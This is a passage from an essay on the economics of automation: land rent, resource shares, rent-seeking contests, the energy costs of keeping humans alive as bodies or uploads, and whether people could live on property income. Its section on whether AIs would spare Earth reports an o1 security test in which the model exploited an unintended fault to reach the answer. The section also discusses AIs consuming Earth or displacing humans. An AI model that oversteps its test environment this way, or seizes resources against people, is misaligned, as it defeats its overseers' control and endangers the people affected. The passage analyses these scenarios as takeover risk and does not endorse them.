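*Land rental values and the agrarian economy* (Clark, 2002) uses records of charity-owned land to estimate the market rent of farmland in England and Wales from 1500 onwards. It finds that income shifted rapidly from workers to landowners around 1600 and again around 1800. However, many farmers had customary leases that let them pay less than the market rent, so they received part of the income from scarce land they did not own. Rent can therefore go to anyone whose claim the courts will enforce, even if someone else holds the title.

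No single figure captures how much of the surplus the rich took, but Milanovic, Lindert and Williamson (2011), in *Pre-Industrial Inequality*, come close. They start from the observation that a poor society cannot be very unequal, because its workers have to eat. If average income is α times what a person needs to survive, and a tiny elite takes everything above that, the Gini coefficient is

maximum Gini = (α − 1) / α

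The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same income, to 1, when one person has it all. The formula for the maximum Gini also gives the surplus as a share of total income. On the island with 100 workers, income is about twice what the workers need, so the maximum Gini and the surplus share are both about one half.

Milanovic and his colleagues then divide the actual Gini by this maximum and call the result the extraction ratio. In a society with a tiny elite and equal incomes for everyone else, the ratio would equal the elite's share of the surplus. Real societies also had merchants, officials and prosperous farmers, so the ratio is only a rough guide to that share, and it does not separate landlords from the rest of the rich. Across 28 societies, from the Roman Empire in AD 14 to British India in 1947, the ratio averaged 77 percent.

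| England and Wales | Average income as a multiple of subsistence | Surplus as a share of income | Extraction ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1290 | 2.1 | 53% | 69% |
| 1688 | 4.7 | 79% | 57% |
| 1759 | 5.9 | 83% | 55% |
| 1801 | 6.7 | 85% | 61% |

Medieval England thus resembled the island, with a surplus of about half of all income. The elite never took all of it, and Milanovic and colleagues suggest that fear of rebellion and the cost of policing held them back. Both restraints depended on ordinary people being numerous and hard to control. The worst cases were colonies. The ratio for Mughal India in 1750 was 113 percent. This may reflect errors in the data, or it may mean that some people were living below subsistence, which they could not do for long. Today the ratio is near 40 percent in the United States and below 28 percent in Sweden. Inequality has changed much less. The average Gini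 was about 46 percent in the old societies and is 41 percent in the countries now on the same territory, but those countries are rich enough to be far more unequal than they are.

Landlords lost their central place when production came to depend less on land. *Malthus to Solow* (Hansen and Prescott, 2002) models this change as the adoption of a second technology that needs no land and becomes profitable only after enough technical progress. But workers did not benefit immediately. According to Allen (2009), real wages in Britain stagnated during the first half of the nineteenth century while output per worker grew, the rate of profit doubled, and profits took a larger share of national income at the expense of both labour and land. Wages began to keep up with productivity only after the middle of the century.

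An AI economy might go through these stages in reverse, with the owners of machines gaining most at first and the owners of land and energy gaining most at the end.

### The share of natural resources today

Eden and Kuruc (2024), in *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size*, find that natural resources (cropland, pasture, timber, and underground fuels and minerals) account for less than 5 percent of the world's income, with no trend over half a century. In 2019 the share was about 3 percent, or very roughly $400 per person.

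That leaves out urban land, and including it would raise the share considerably. The economist Philip Trammell points out in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that urban land is valuable because other people are nearby. It might lose much of that value if businesses no longer needed workers or customers close by.

If machines took over all work soon, most of the income that now goes to wages would therefore go to the owners of chips, robots and factories. Trammell expects the share of income that goes to capital, which has been between 20 and 40 percent in rich countries, to approach 100 percent. Whatever those owners receive beyond the cost of maintaining and replacing their machines is also surplus, and it can last as long as there are not yet enough machines. In the worked economy, that stage is over, and owning AIs brings in nothing beyond their running costs. (Real investors would probably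 stop a little earlier, since few people build a machine that only pays for itself.)

Trammell presumes that the share of natural resources would also rise to 100 percent if technology came close to its limits and people filled the world with solar panels and robot factories. This is consistent with the worked economy, where land receives half of output, because land's share depends on how one counts upkeep. Statisticians treat a person's wage as income, because somebody lives on it, but a machine's electricity and repairs as costs. If the AIs count as machines, 50 of the 100 units are costs. The remaining 50 are the economy's entire net income, and all of that is rent.

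How fast the share rises depends on how well other inputs can replace natural resources. Eden and Kuruc use a formula that amounts to

share / (1 − share) = constant × (resources / other inputs)^ρ

where "other inputs" combines labour and capital. If ρ is zero, the share never changes, however scarce resources become. If ρ is negative, labour and machines are poor replacements for land and energy, so the owners of land and energy take a growing share as everything else multiplies. Starting from 3 percent, with the amount of resources fixed, the share would become:

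| ρ | Other inputs grow 100-fold | Other inputs grow 10,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| 0 | 3% | 3% |
| −0.5 | 24% | 76% |
| −1 | 76% | 99.7% |

The past fifty years suggest a value near zero. Labour and capital grew much faster than the use of farmland, fresh water, timber or wild fish, yet resources' share did not change. Eden and Kuruc conclude that a large rise is unlikely, but they are considering a human population close to the sizes already seen. An economy that copies its workers would soon exceed that range. Engineers have also found ways to use less land and energy per unit of output, but fewer will remain to be found as technology advances. The evidence therefore supports Trammell's view that the share could stay low for a long time, but gives little indication of where it would end up.

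A low share means resource owners would not be the main beneficiaries of the early boom. Trammell notes that even if the poorest countries owned all the world's natural resources, they would probably not receive more than 5 percent of world income for a long time. But foreigners own much of what lies in developing countries, including about half of South Africa's resources. Even in a country with plenty of sunlight or lithium, most of the rent might go abroad.

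### When nobody owns the land

But competition can destroy the surplus if no one owns the scarce resource. Suppose anyone may send AIs to farm the land in the worked example and receive an equal share of the harvest for each one. With 10,000 AIs, each share is 0.01, twice the cost of running an AI, so sending more is profitable. The number of AIs grows until it reaches 40,000, when output is 200 and each share is 0.005, equal to the running cost.

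| | Land with owners | Land open to all |
|---|---|---|
| AIs | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Output | 100 | 200 |
| Upkeep | 50 | 200 |
| Surplus | 50 | 0 |

The economy without owners is twice as large but produces no surplus. A landlord would have stopped at 10,000 AIs, because each additional one adds less to the harvest than it costs to run. Without a landlord, people keep sending AIs past that point because they ignore how much each one reduces everyone else's share. Fishing fleets deplete open seas for the same reason.

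Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, applies this logic to space. He imagines that settlers have been spreading from star to star for a very long time, and that whoever reaches an empty system first gets it. He thinks that property rights in empty systems would be especially hard to enforce against settlers who travel at a large fraction of the speed of light. Each settlement grows for a while and then launches ships, many of which hit dust or break down on the way. The number of new settlements it founds is

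G = N / A

where N is the number of ships it launches and A is the number it has to launch for one to survive.

Suppose a settlement launches a million ships and ten of them found new settlements, so that G is 10. Some settlers could then leave earlier or fly further between stops. They would lose more ships but still multiply, and they would pull ahead. Their descendants would become the new frontier, where others could overtake them in the same way. This stops only when G has fallen to 1. A settlement at the front that launches a million ships then has one successor on average, because settlers there have given up all their potential growth to arrive first.

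Even this race would leave some resources unused. Hanson compares it to a wildfire that burns the kindling but hardly touches the tree trunks. Settlers in a hurry would use only resources that let them grow quickly. Collecting most of a star's light might take too long to be worthwhile, and Hanson offers this as one possible explanation for why the stars we can see look unused even if settlers have already passed by. But slower settlers might come later for what the first wave left.

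It is uncertain whether such a race would happen. Hanson's settlers make short trips over many generations, which gives selection time to favour the fastest. *Space races* instead describes a few long jumps, which would weaken this pressure and might leave large amounts of resources for later use. In a later essay, Hanson wrote that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial period.

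A surplus that anyone may draw on has the same weakness as land that anyone may farm. Bostrom points out that a welfare programme that guaranteed uploads a minimum income and let them copy themselves without limit would quickly go bankrupt, however fast the economy grew. In the example economy, the landlords' 50 units could support 10,000 idle uploads at 0.005 units each. If one upload and its copies doubled in number every day, there would be more than 10,000 of them within two weeks.

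### Fighting over land that has an owner

Ownership protects the surplus only while others respect it. If they do not, rivals may spend much of the rent's value competing for it. Countries might buy weapons, thieves might commit burglary, and property owners might hire guards. Companies may lobby for a law that transfers the land to them. Economists call this lobbying rent-seeking, which means spending resources to obtain existing wealth instead of producing more.

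A standard way to estimate the loss is a model named after the economist Gordon Tullock. Several rivals compete for a prize worth V, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. A rival that spends x while the others together spend S can expect to gain

V × x / (x + S) − x

It will increase x as long as another unit of spending adds more than one unit to its expected winnings. If there are *n* equal rivals, each ends up spending

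x = V × (n − 1) / n²

and together they spend V × (n − 1) / n.

If two powers compete for the 50 units of rent in the worked economy, each spends 12.5, so half of the rent is gone. Each wins half the time and gains 12.5 on average after its spending. If they divided the land peacefully and disarmed, each would get 25. But neither can safely disarm alone, since the other could then take everything while spending almost nothing. With ten equal rivals, total spending rises to 45, and with a hundred it rises to 49.5, nearly all of the rent.

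Cheap AI labour does not reduce this loss. Before the AIs arrived, the rent was 5, and two rivals would have spent 2.5 fighting over it, enough to keep 50 human soldiers. Now they spend 25, enough to run 5,000 AIs. The rivals spend in proportion to the prize, so when soldiers become cheaper, they use more of them.

Some of this spending may not be lost. A bribe, for instance, only moves money to an official, who can buy food with it. But the model assumes that the winner receives the land undamaged, and a real war could ruin it. The model also treats the contest as a single event, whereas powers that expect to deal with each other for centuries may keep a truce for the same reason that traders who expect to meet again stay honest.

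Much more of the rent survives when spending has little effect on who wins. Suppose each rival's chance of winning is proportional to x^r instead of x. Two equal rivals then spend a total of r × V / 2, provided r is at most 2. If r is 0.2, as it might be where defence is much easier than attack, a rival that doubles its spending improves its odds by only 15 percent. The rivals spend 5 in total and 45 remains. If r is 2, they spend the full 50. Secure property rights are the extreme case in which r is zero, because no amount of spending changes who owns the land.

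A large difference in strength also preserves most of the surplus, but the stronger side can expect to get nearly all of what is left. If one side can fight at a ninth of the other's cost, each side in the original contest spends 4.5, and 41 of the 50 units survive. The stronger side wins nine times out of ten and can expect to keep 40.5 after its expenses, while the weaker side can expect 0.5. Humans who had to defend their land against much more capable AIs would probably be the weaker side, and a large surplus would then do little to keep them alive.

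## How much would it take to keep humans alive, as bodies or as uploads?

A human body runs on about 100 watts, roughly the power of an old-fashioned light bulb. In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses this figure to calculate that keeping everyone's body going would take 0.8 terawatts (800 billion watts). The world economy already uses about 20 terawatts, so by this measure feeding humanity would take about 4% of current energy use.

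### The energy and land that bodies need

Supplying 100 watts of food takes far more than 100 watts of sunlight, because crops turn little of the light they receive into food. The Sun delivers around 180 watts per square metre, averaged over day, night and the seasons. An average hectare of grain yields about four tonnes a year, or roughly 0.2 watts of food energy per square metre. A person who ate only grain would therefore need about 500 square metres of field.

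In practice people use much more land than that, because they eat meat, burn crops as fuel and let food rot. Farms and pastures cover about 48 million square kilometres, a third of the world's land, or 6,000 square metres per person. Housing adds little, since towns and roads cover only about 1 percent of the land, but it accounts for a larger share of energy use. People use about 2,500 watts each, on average, to heat and light buildings, travel and run industry.

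| | Terawatts | Watts per person |
|---|---|---|
| Food that people eat | 0.8 | 100 |
| All the fuel and electricity people use | 20 | 2,500 |
| Sunlight on farms and pastures | 9,000 | 1.1 million |
| Sunlight reaching Earth | 174,000 | 22 million |
| The Sun's whole output | 380 trillion | 4.8 × 10¹⁶ |

A human body needs 100 watts of food energy, and Earth receives 22 million watts of sunlight per person. Food therefore accounts for only about one part in 200,000 of that energy, but people also depend on the rest of the sunlight to keep the oceans liquid and bring rain.

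Technology could reduce the land people need by using more energy to make food. Some companies already make protein by feeding bacteria hydrogen made with electricity. Suppose factories could make a complete diet this way, turning a tenth of the electricity they use into food energy. Each person would then need 1,000 watts of electricity, which 28 square metres of good solar panels could supply. Panels for eight billion people would cover an area slightly smaller than the United Kingdom. The factories would use 8 terawatts, more than twice the world's present electricity supply.

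### The computing power that uploads need

Uploads would need no farms, but nobody knows how much computing they would need, because nobody knows which details of a brain they would have to reproduce. In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published a roadmap with estimates for different levels of detail. A model that treats groups of neurons as single units would need about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and one that follows individual molecules would need 10⁴³. According to AI Impacts (2015), participants in the workshop behind the roadmap found three levels most plausible: a network of neurons that send each other pulses (10¹⁸), the electrical activity inside each neuron (10²²), and the cells' metabolism (10²⁵).

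The roadmap also projected that a million dollars would buy enough computing power for the simplest of these three in 2019 on optimistic assumptions, or in 2042 on cautious ones. The optimistic date proved too early, as the thousand or so Nvidia H100 chips needed still cost tens of millions of dollars.

Matching a brain's abilities is a different goal from emulating a particular brain. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation, published an investigation of how much computing would match the brain's performance at tasks, and Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ operations per second is an estimate of that kind. Doing an accountant's work with AI may take far less computing than keeping the accountant alive as an upload.

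*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) still calls the hardware requirements "radically uncertain". It calculates the computing needed to simulate each neuron as five electrical compartments, whereas the 2008 estimate of 10²² assumed about ten thousand. Simulating a human brain with five compartments per neuron would require a computer close in power to xAI's Colossus, which had 100,000 H100 chips and a theoretical speed of about 10²⁰ operations per second. The model omits the lasting changes in connections by which brains learn, so such an upload could not form new memories.

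An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second and uses roughly 1,000 watts, including its share of cooling and other equipment. That is a trillionth of a joule per operation. Physics allows much less. At room temperature, erasing one bit of information takes at least

k × T × ln 2 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. If each operation erases a thousand bits, it needs at least 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules, about 300,000 times less than it uses on an H100.

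| Level of detail | Operations per second | Power with H100 chips | Power near the room-temperature limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 1 kilowatt | 0.003 watts |
| Neurons that send pulses | 10¹⁸ | 1 megawatt | 3 watts |
| Five compartments per neuron | 10²⁰ | 100 megawatts | 300 watts |
| Detailed electrical activity | 10²² | 10 gigawatts | 30 kilowatts |
| Metabolism | 10²⁵ | 10 terawatts | 30 megawatts |

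At today's efficiency, even an upload made of simple pulsing neurons would use as much power as 10,000 human bodies. Eight billion such uploads would use 8,000 terawatts, 400 times what the world economy uses now. Near the physical limit of efficiency, the same upload would need only 3 watts. But an upload that had to include metabolism would need 30 megawatts even near that limit, more than one person's share of all the sunlight reaching Earth.

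Colder hardware lowers the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, and reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle use even less. *On Eating the Sun* points out that a reversible computer need not use up its energy quickly as it calculates. A brain uses about 20 watts, so whatever it does is possible at that power, but simulating a physical process step by step can take far more energy than the process itself.

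The largest experiment so far suggests that actual simulations still fall short of the table's estimates. Researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,012 graphics processors, and the model ran 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain. If each processor used 300 watts, the machine used about 4 megawatts, and running at full speed would have taken several hundred. Zanichelli and colleagues say that memory and the speed at which chips exchange data limit simulations of this size more than arithmetic does. They also say that updating a connection only when a neuron fires, instead of ten thousand times a second, could cut the computing needed by a few orders of magnitude.

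### Living slowly, or not all the time

A body needs food every day, but an upload can use less power by running more slowly. Sandberg and Bostrom note that a slower emulation's simulated environment needs proportionally less computing, and so does the emulation itself. An upload that needs 1 megawatt at normal speed could run on 1 kilowatt at a thousandth of that speed, though it would then experience only about nine hours per calendar year.

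Running an upload slowly would reduce the energy it uses per year, but not the energy it uses per hour of experience. Slowing down is most useful to an upload that expects computing to improve. If it stops and restarts when hardware is a thousand times more efficient, the same energy will give it a thousand times as much experience. While stopped, it needs only storage, perhaps 8,000 terabytes at the simplest plausible level of detail. Disks can hold that without power, although someone has to replace them as they age.

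One participant in the discussion of *Superintelligence 18* suggests limiting the number of new households of copies each year in line with economic growth. Copies waiting for a place could run extremely slowly or be switched off and compressed. This would prevent a population explosion without killing anyone, but people who are switched off could not object if nobody switched them on again.

Uploads can also live where energy is cheap. They need no breathable air or farmland nearby, so a desert, a polar region or an orbit around the Sun would suit them if the hardware worked there. Several uploads could share a machine, with one running while another sleeps. For housing, they would need a virtual environment. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that simulating one convincingly for all the senses would take several hundred trillion operations per second, less than a single H100 chip can perform.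 Current hardware could do this on under 1,000 watts, compared with the 2,500 watts that an average person uses on top of food.

### How close is brain emulation?

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* divides uploading into two problems: scanning a particular brain and making the scan work. Complete wiring maps exist for a worm with 302 neurons and for the fruit fly, which has about 140,000 in its brain. The largest piece of human brain scanned in similar detail is one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole. Software found about 16,000 cells in it, but experts had fully checked only 104 of the neurons when the data came out. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that scanning an entire human brain within ten years would take about 30,000 electron microscopes working in parallel.

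Brain scanning is quickly getting cheaper. In 2023, the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping a mouse brain could take 17 years and cost billions of dollars, mostly to pay people to correct the software's mistakes. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* estimates about five years and $100 million. Researchers can now swell brain tissue enough for ordinary light microscopes to resolve it, mark neurons in different colours, and let AI do most of the checking. The essay, written by someone who used to find brain emulation absurd, says a human brain will probably run on a computer within a few decades.

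A wiring map alone doesn't show how strongly each connection acts or how it changes with learning. This limitation became a public controversy in March 2026, when the company Eon Systems showed a virtual fly that walked, cleaned itself and ate. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, its chief executive, Andregg (2026), reported "91% behavior accuracy". That number matches a result from the 2024 brain model that Eon used. Of the model's 164 predictions about feeding and grooming circuits, such as which neurons would respond to sugar, 91 percent agreed with experiments on real flies. Those tests did not involve the virtual body, so they provide little evidence about whether the virtual fly moved for the same reasons as a living one.

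Троицкий вариант — Наука's *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in a Russian science newspaper, separates the model's measurements from its assumptions. The map supplied the connections and the number of contacts in each. Separate software predicted which signalling chemical each neuron used, and the modellers gave every neuron the same firing threshold and timing because nobody could measure them individually. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* asks how the brain model could control the body, since it seemed to lack the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, responded by calling for agreed definitions and tests of success.

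The model is a scientific achievement, but it does not preserve an individual fly. It cannot learn, and nobody has shown that it contains anything the original fly had learned. The most important parts of a human upload would be the ability to learn and what the person had already learned.

A machine that only resembles someone would be much easier to build. Zanichelli and colleagues imagine a language model trained on a person's diary. It might copy their style and opinions well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably invent one. They call such a system a simulation because it reproduces behaviour without reproducing its causes. The same doubt may apply to some larger projects. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train a model of the human brain on data collected over five years.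 Such a model could predict brain activity well without being any particular person.

Forecasts of uploading based on the work of today's few hundred specialists could put its arrival too late, because AIs would do the research in a fully automated economy. Uploading might then arrive soon after full automation, but people would still have to stay alive until it did.

### Would the upload be the same person?

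Scanning a brain slice by slice destroys it. Whether the patient survives as an upload depends on what makes someone the same person over time. If what matters is that their memories, character and goals continue, an accurate upload may be enough. If a person is a living organism, the patient dies and a new being wakes up with their memories. The first view is harder to hold if uploads can be copied, because two uploads from one scan would have equally good claims to be the original, yet they would be two people who soon had different thoughts.

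Researchers also disagree about how much of the body an upload would have to include, and Zanichelli and colleagues set out both sides. Hormones affect mood and drives, and a person's learned movements fit the length of their limbs and the strength of their muscles, so a generic body might change who they are. But people who lose limbs or receive new organs keep their memories and remain recognisably themselves, so an adequate body might only need to supply sensory input and respond to the brain's commands. Better simulations could show how much behaviour changes with a different body, but not whether the person had survived.

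If uploading kills the original person, as some people believe, the energy figures for uploads show only how little energy it would take to keep someone else alive afterward. Citizens who believe this would not see uploading as a way to stay alive if a government offered it to them instead of food.

### Why a small share can still be expensive

These physical quantities are tiny compared with the Sun's output, but even a tiny share of a resource costs what others would pay for it. In the worked economy, the plot that fed one person became ten times more expensive once the AIs arrived. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, uses this point to argue against the hope that even a minute share of an astronomically large economy would make everyone rich. He mentions the role of biofuels in recent famines, when drivers in effect outbid hungry people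 for crops.

Pueyo also expects advanced technology to turn most shortages into a shortage of energy, because with enough energy a factory can recover scattered minerals or imitate natural products. The price machines would pay for energy would then set the price of nearly everything, including food.

Suppose that a landowner can cover farmland with solar panels, which turn a tenth of the sunlight into electricity once gaps between them are included. Suppose also that each kilowatt runs an AI that earns 10 cents an hour after paying for everything except the land. A landowner who feeds a person instead gives up the following income:

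| How the person eats | Electricity given up | Income given up per year |
|---|---|---|
| From today's average farmland (6,000 m²) | 108 kilowatts | $95,000 |
| From grain alone (500 m²) | 9 kilowatts | $8,000 |
| From a food factory | 1 kilowatt | $900 |

The 10 cents is a made-up figure. American farmers rent a hectare of cropland for about $400 a year, because chips are scarce and there is plenty of room for solar panels. But if investors kept adding chips until suitable land ran short, people would have to compete with prices like these. Food factories would then greatly lower the cost of survival. The danger would be greatest if farmland prices rose before these factories could feed everyone.

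Some uses of Earth would make it uninhabitable for people, however much was spent on keeping them alive. Nearly all the energy that computers use turns into heat, and Pueyo points out that this would eventually limit growth on Earth even if fusion supplied unlimited clean power. Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. Machines that released another 1,200 terawatts would add 1 percent to this, or about 2.4 watts per square metre, which is more than half the heating effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. If fusion met all new demand and energy use grew by 10 percent a year from today's 20 terawatts, energy use would reach 1,200 terawatts in about 43 years. Machines could be built to tolerate a much hotter planet more easily than people and their crops could adapt to one.

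### Would AIs spare Earth a little sunlight?

AIs could avoid overheating Earth by moving their industry into space, where they might build a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of solar collectors that captures nearly all of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky wrote his essay to refute the argument, sometimes made by optimists, that AIs with a whole solar system to use would have no reason to bother with Earth. Earth covers only 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sky as seen from the Sun, so leaving a gap for it would reduce the energy the AIs collect by that fraction. The same fraction of the French businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77. Arnault would hardly notice losing $77, but nobody can expect to receive it from him unless he wants to give it.

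Yudkowsky then considers whether people could buy the sunlight. Arnault might pay $77 for a cookie he badly wanted, but not if he could get it more cheaply elsewhere. Similarly, people could buy Earth's sunlight with their work only if they could use the sunlight to make something worth more to the AIs than what the AIs could make with it themselves. MIRI's essay calls this unlikely, and adds that the usual arithmetic of comparative advantage assumes both trading partners continue to exist. Europeans who reached the Americas could often gain more by taking the inhabitants' land than by trading with them.

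An AI might also be content with a few gigawatts and leave the rest alone. Yudkowsky replies that a company would regard such an unambitious AI as a failure and build another. As evidence that training on difficult problems produces persistence, he describes a security test of OpenAI's model o1. A fault in the test had prevented the program that o1 was supposed to break into from starting. o1 found a second fault, used it to start the program, and made it output the answer. The episode shows that a model can persistently pursue a task someone has given it, but it is much weaker evidence that a model would want unlimited resources for itself.

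*But why would the AI kill us?* gives another reason an AI might use up Earth early. Plants and animals contain energy that it could burn, perhaps ten times as much per square metre as a day of sunlight provides, according to the author's rough recollection. This might let its probes leave sooner and reach galaxies that would otherwise drift out of range. But the gain would be very small, because all living things together hold about 2 × 10²² joules, which the Sun gives off in less than a ten-thousandth of a second. An AI that could not yet collect much sunlight would have more reason to want that energy.

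Yudkowsky's conclusion applies to AIs that don't care about people at all, and a reader commenting on *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* agrees with it on that condition. Slight concern could change the outcome. A billionth of the Sun's output is about twice the sunlight that reaches Earth, so AIs that devoted that much to people could leave Earth all of its sunlight. Many people would pay a trivial sum to save an animal species they will never see, and AIs that learned from human writing might have a similar preference. Yudkowsky accepts that an AI that wanted to keep people alive could easily spare the resources, but he doubts that anyone knows how to make an AI want to.

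The gap might let out more sunlight than he calculates, although still very little. Earth moves, so a fixed gap would have to run all the way around its orbit. It would let out about one part in 24,000 of the Sun's light, roughly 100,000 times as much as a gap that followed the planet. AIs could avoid this loss by turning collectors aside as Earth passed.

AIs might take the Sun apart to build computers from its matter. *On Eating the Sun* notes that the Sun contains the vast majority of the matter within four light-years. The AIs could still light Earth artificially. Fusing about 280 kilograms of hydrogen a second would replace all the sunlight Earth receives, and doing so for a billion years would use about four trillionths of the Sun's mass.

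Slight concern for human survival would be a less reliable protection if AIs could satisfy it with fewer resources. Leaving Earth its sunlight takes 174,000 terawatts, but feeding eight billion people takes only 0.8 terawatts of food, though producing it wastes a good deal more. An AI that cared a little about human survival might move everyone into enclosed habitats and take the planet. It might also scan everyone and store the scans, without asking whether they would consider this survival.

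How much the AIs would give up by sparing Earth also depends on when they do it. Once they have spread through the solar system, Earth is a negligible part of what they own. Before then, nearly all of their land, metals and factories are on Earth, and today's farms alone take up a third of its land. AIs with a very slight preference for human survival might gladly spare Earth later but refuse to do so early on, when they would have to give up the most.

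Trade would be more promising if people offered what they already have instead of their future work. While people still control power stations, land and chip factories, AIs might promise them future sunlight as part of a deal to use these assets. This would be a good deal for AIs that expected to become rich enough, but the promise would be worth something to people only if the AIs kept it after they no longer needed anything in return.

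## Could humans live on the income from what they own?

When machines take over the last human jobs, people will still own the farmland, power stations and chip factories that the machines depend on. They could live as landlords do, on what others pay to use their property. Whether that would be enough depends on how much each person owns, how fast that wealth grows and how fast the cost of living rises.

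### Getting rich without working

Hanson's 1994 essay on uploads gives the basic reason for optimism. Copying workers lowers wages but raises total wealth, so people who own a fair share of everything can lose their wages and still be better off. Suppose the average person receives 60 units a year in wages and 40 from property. If wages disappear, that person is better off once property income has grown more than 2.5-fold. Someone with a tenth of the average property starts with 64 units (60 in wages and 4 from property) and breaks even only when property income has grown 16-fold, and someone with no property never breaks even.

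Hanson attaches two conditions. First, investors have to receive a large part of what the new workers earn. In his scenario, uploads repay the loans for their hardware out of their wages, which works only if the law enforces such loans. Second, people have to spread their wealth across many kinds of property before wages fall. This is difficult because most people's main asset is their own ability to work. Hanson suggests letting them exchange a fraction of their future wages for shares in investment funds. He warns that some people might decline and later demand that politicians fix their mistake.

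His 2001 paper on growth estimates how fast property income might rise. In the simplest of Hanson's models, once machines can replace workers, output grows each year by

(a + m × d) / (1 − k − m)

where a is the yearly improvement in general technology and d is the yearly fall in computer prices. The exponents k and m measure how strongly output responds to ordinary capital and to computers, including those that do human jobs. Hanson sets a at 1 percent, k at 0.5 and m at 0.27, and lets computer prices halve every two years, which makes d about 35 percent. Output then grows 45 percent a year and doubles every 18 months, compared with every 16 years before. Growth is so fast because part of any extra output goes into building more machines, which raise output again.

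Human wages in this model fall as fast as computer prices. After ten years, a worker's wage would be down 97 percent, while someone who had kept the same fraction of the world's capital would have about 90 times the income. But the model assumes that humans keep a constant fraction and includes no mechanism for how they would. It also assumes that computer prices keep halving, which cannot continue forever.

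In a talk about *The Age of Em*, Hanson goes further and suggests that an economy of uploads might double every month, which would turn $1,000 into $4 million within a year. All humans would have to retire at once, and since they start out owning all the capital, they would collectively get rich very quickly. Those who own little besides their ability to work would starve unless they had insurance or someone shared with them. Hanson notes that past societies have sometimes made such arrangements and sometimes not. He expects this era to last perhaps a year or two and does not say what would follow.

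Caplan complained on Econlib that *The Age of Em* barely discusses these humans, although by its own account they become "fabulously wealthy people of leisure almost overnight". In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, a later assessment on Bet On It, he worried that a small minority holding so much wealth while contributing nothing would invite conflict.

### How large a fortune would be enough?

If someone's property earns a return *r*, and their living costs start at *c* a year and rise at a rate *p*, they can live on it forever if their wealth is at least

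W = c / (r − p)

To see why, suppose someone sets money aside today for each future year. After *t* years, the annual bill has grown to c × e^(pt), but each dollar invested today has grown to e^(rt). Covering that year's bill therefore takes c × e^(−(r−p)t) today, and the amounts for all future years add up to c / (r − p).

For a person who needs $10,000 in the first year and earns 10 percent, the results are:

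| Yearly rise in living costs | Fortune needed |
|---|---|
| 0% | $100,000 |
| 4% | $167,000 |
| 8% | $500,000 |
| 9% | $1 million |
| 10% | No fortune is enough |

If prices rise 9 percent a year, the millionaire can spend only 1 percent of the fortune in the first year and must reinvest the rest of the return to keep up. If they rise 10 percent, any fortune eventually runs out, as the million dollars did in the earlier example of rising living costs.

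The return must be measured after taxes, fees and wear. A computer chip might rent for 40 percent of its price each year but lose 30 percent of its value as it ages and better chips appear, which leaves 10 percent. An owner who spent all the rent would, after five years, have chips worth only 17 percent of what they originally cost.

Having children also raises the wealth required. If a family grows by 2 percent a year, its total living costs rise that much faster, and the $167,000 in the table becomes $250,000. According to *Superintelligence 17*, Bostrom sees an advantage in having parents support their children from their own wealth. A family that grows quickly then makes itself poorer, but it cannot use up shared funds that everyone else relies on.

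In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 415* (2026), Scott Alexander reassures worried savers by calculating that if the economy grows a hundredfold, $25,000 in the stock market today becomes $2.5 million. This reassurance depends heavily on *p*. If living costs stay at $10,000 a year, $2.5 million is far more than anyone needs. But if living costs also grew a hundredfold, to $1 million a year, it would cover about two and a half years, as $25,000 does now.

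Costs would probably rise that much only if land or energy became very scarce. Landowners would then have some protection, because the rents they collect would rise along with their food bills, but people living on a fixed income from savings would have none.

Alexander worries most that people whose jobs disappear early may run out of money before the growth arrives. He recommends saving enough to last until then.

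### Who owns what now

Many people have no such savings. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel report that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. In 2022, 42 percent owned no shares. The richest 1 percent of households hold 54 percent of the publicly traded shares owned by American households, the next 9 percent hold 39 percent, and the poorer half hold 1 percent. The average household in the richest 1 percent therefore owns about 2,700 times as much stock as the average household in the poorer half.

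Real estate, mostly the homes they live in, makes up about half of what the poorer half of Americans own. A house saves its owner rent but provides no income to buy food, and Trammell and Patel doubt that it would gain much value from automation. A modest family home in Kansas City is of no use to a robot factory, and future billionaires will not want it either. The median American house costs $411,000, which would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. At today's world average, that much farmland feeds 300 people, though dry pasture would feed far fewer. The land would protect its owner against rising food prices much better than the house would.

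The World Inequality Report 2022 estimated that the poorest half of the world's adults held 2 percent of all wealth, or about $4,100 each, while the richest tenth held 76 percent. The World Bank counts people as extremely poor if they live on less than $3 a day, about $1,100 a year. If investments return 10 percent a year and costs rise 4 percent a year, a person would need about $18,000 to sustain even that standard of living, more than four times what the average adult in the poorest half owns.

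If property earned 45 percent a year, as fast as output grows in Hanson's model, $2,700 of it would provide enough income to live on. The average member of the poorer half could then live on their property, although many in that half own much less or nothing.

People in poor countries also stand to lose their best chance of catching up. For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because they could import equipment and methods that made their workers more productive. Trammell and Patel expect this faster growth to stop once machines replace workers. Each country's income per person would then stay roughly in proportion to the capital it had at the start.

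### Would ownership keep concentrating?

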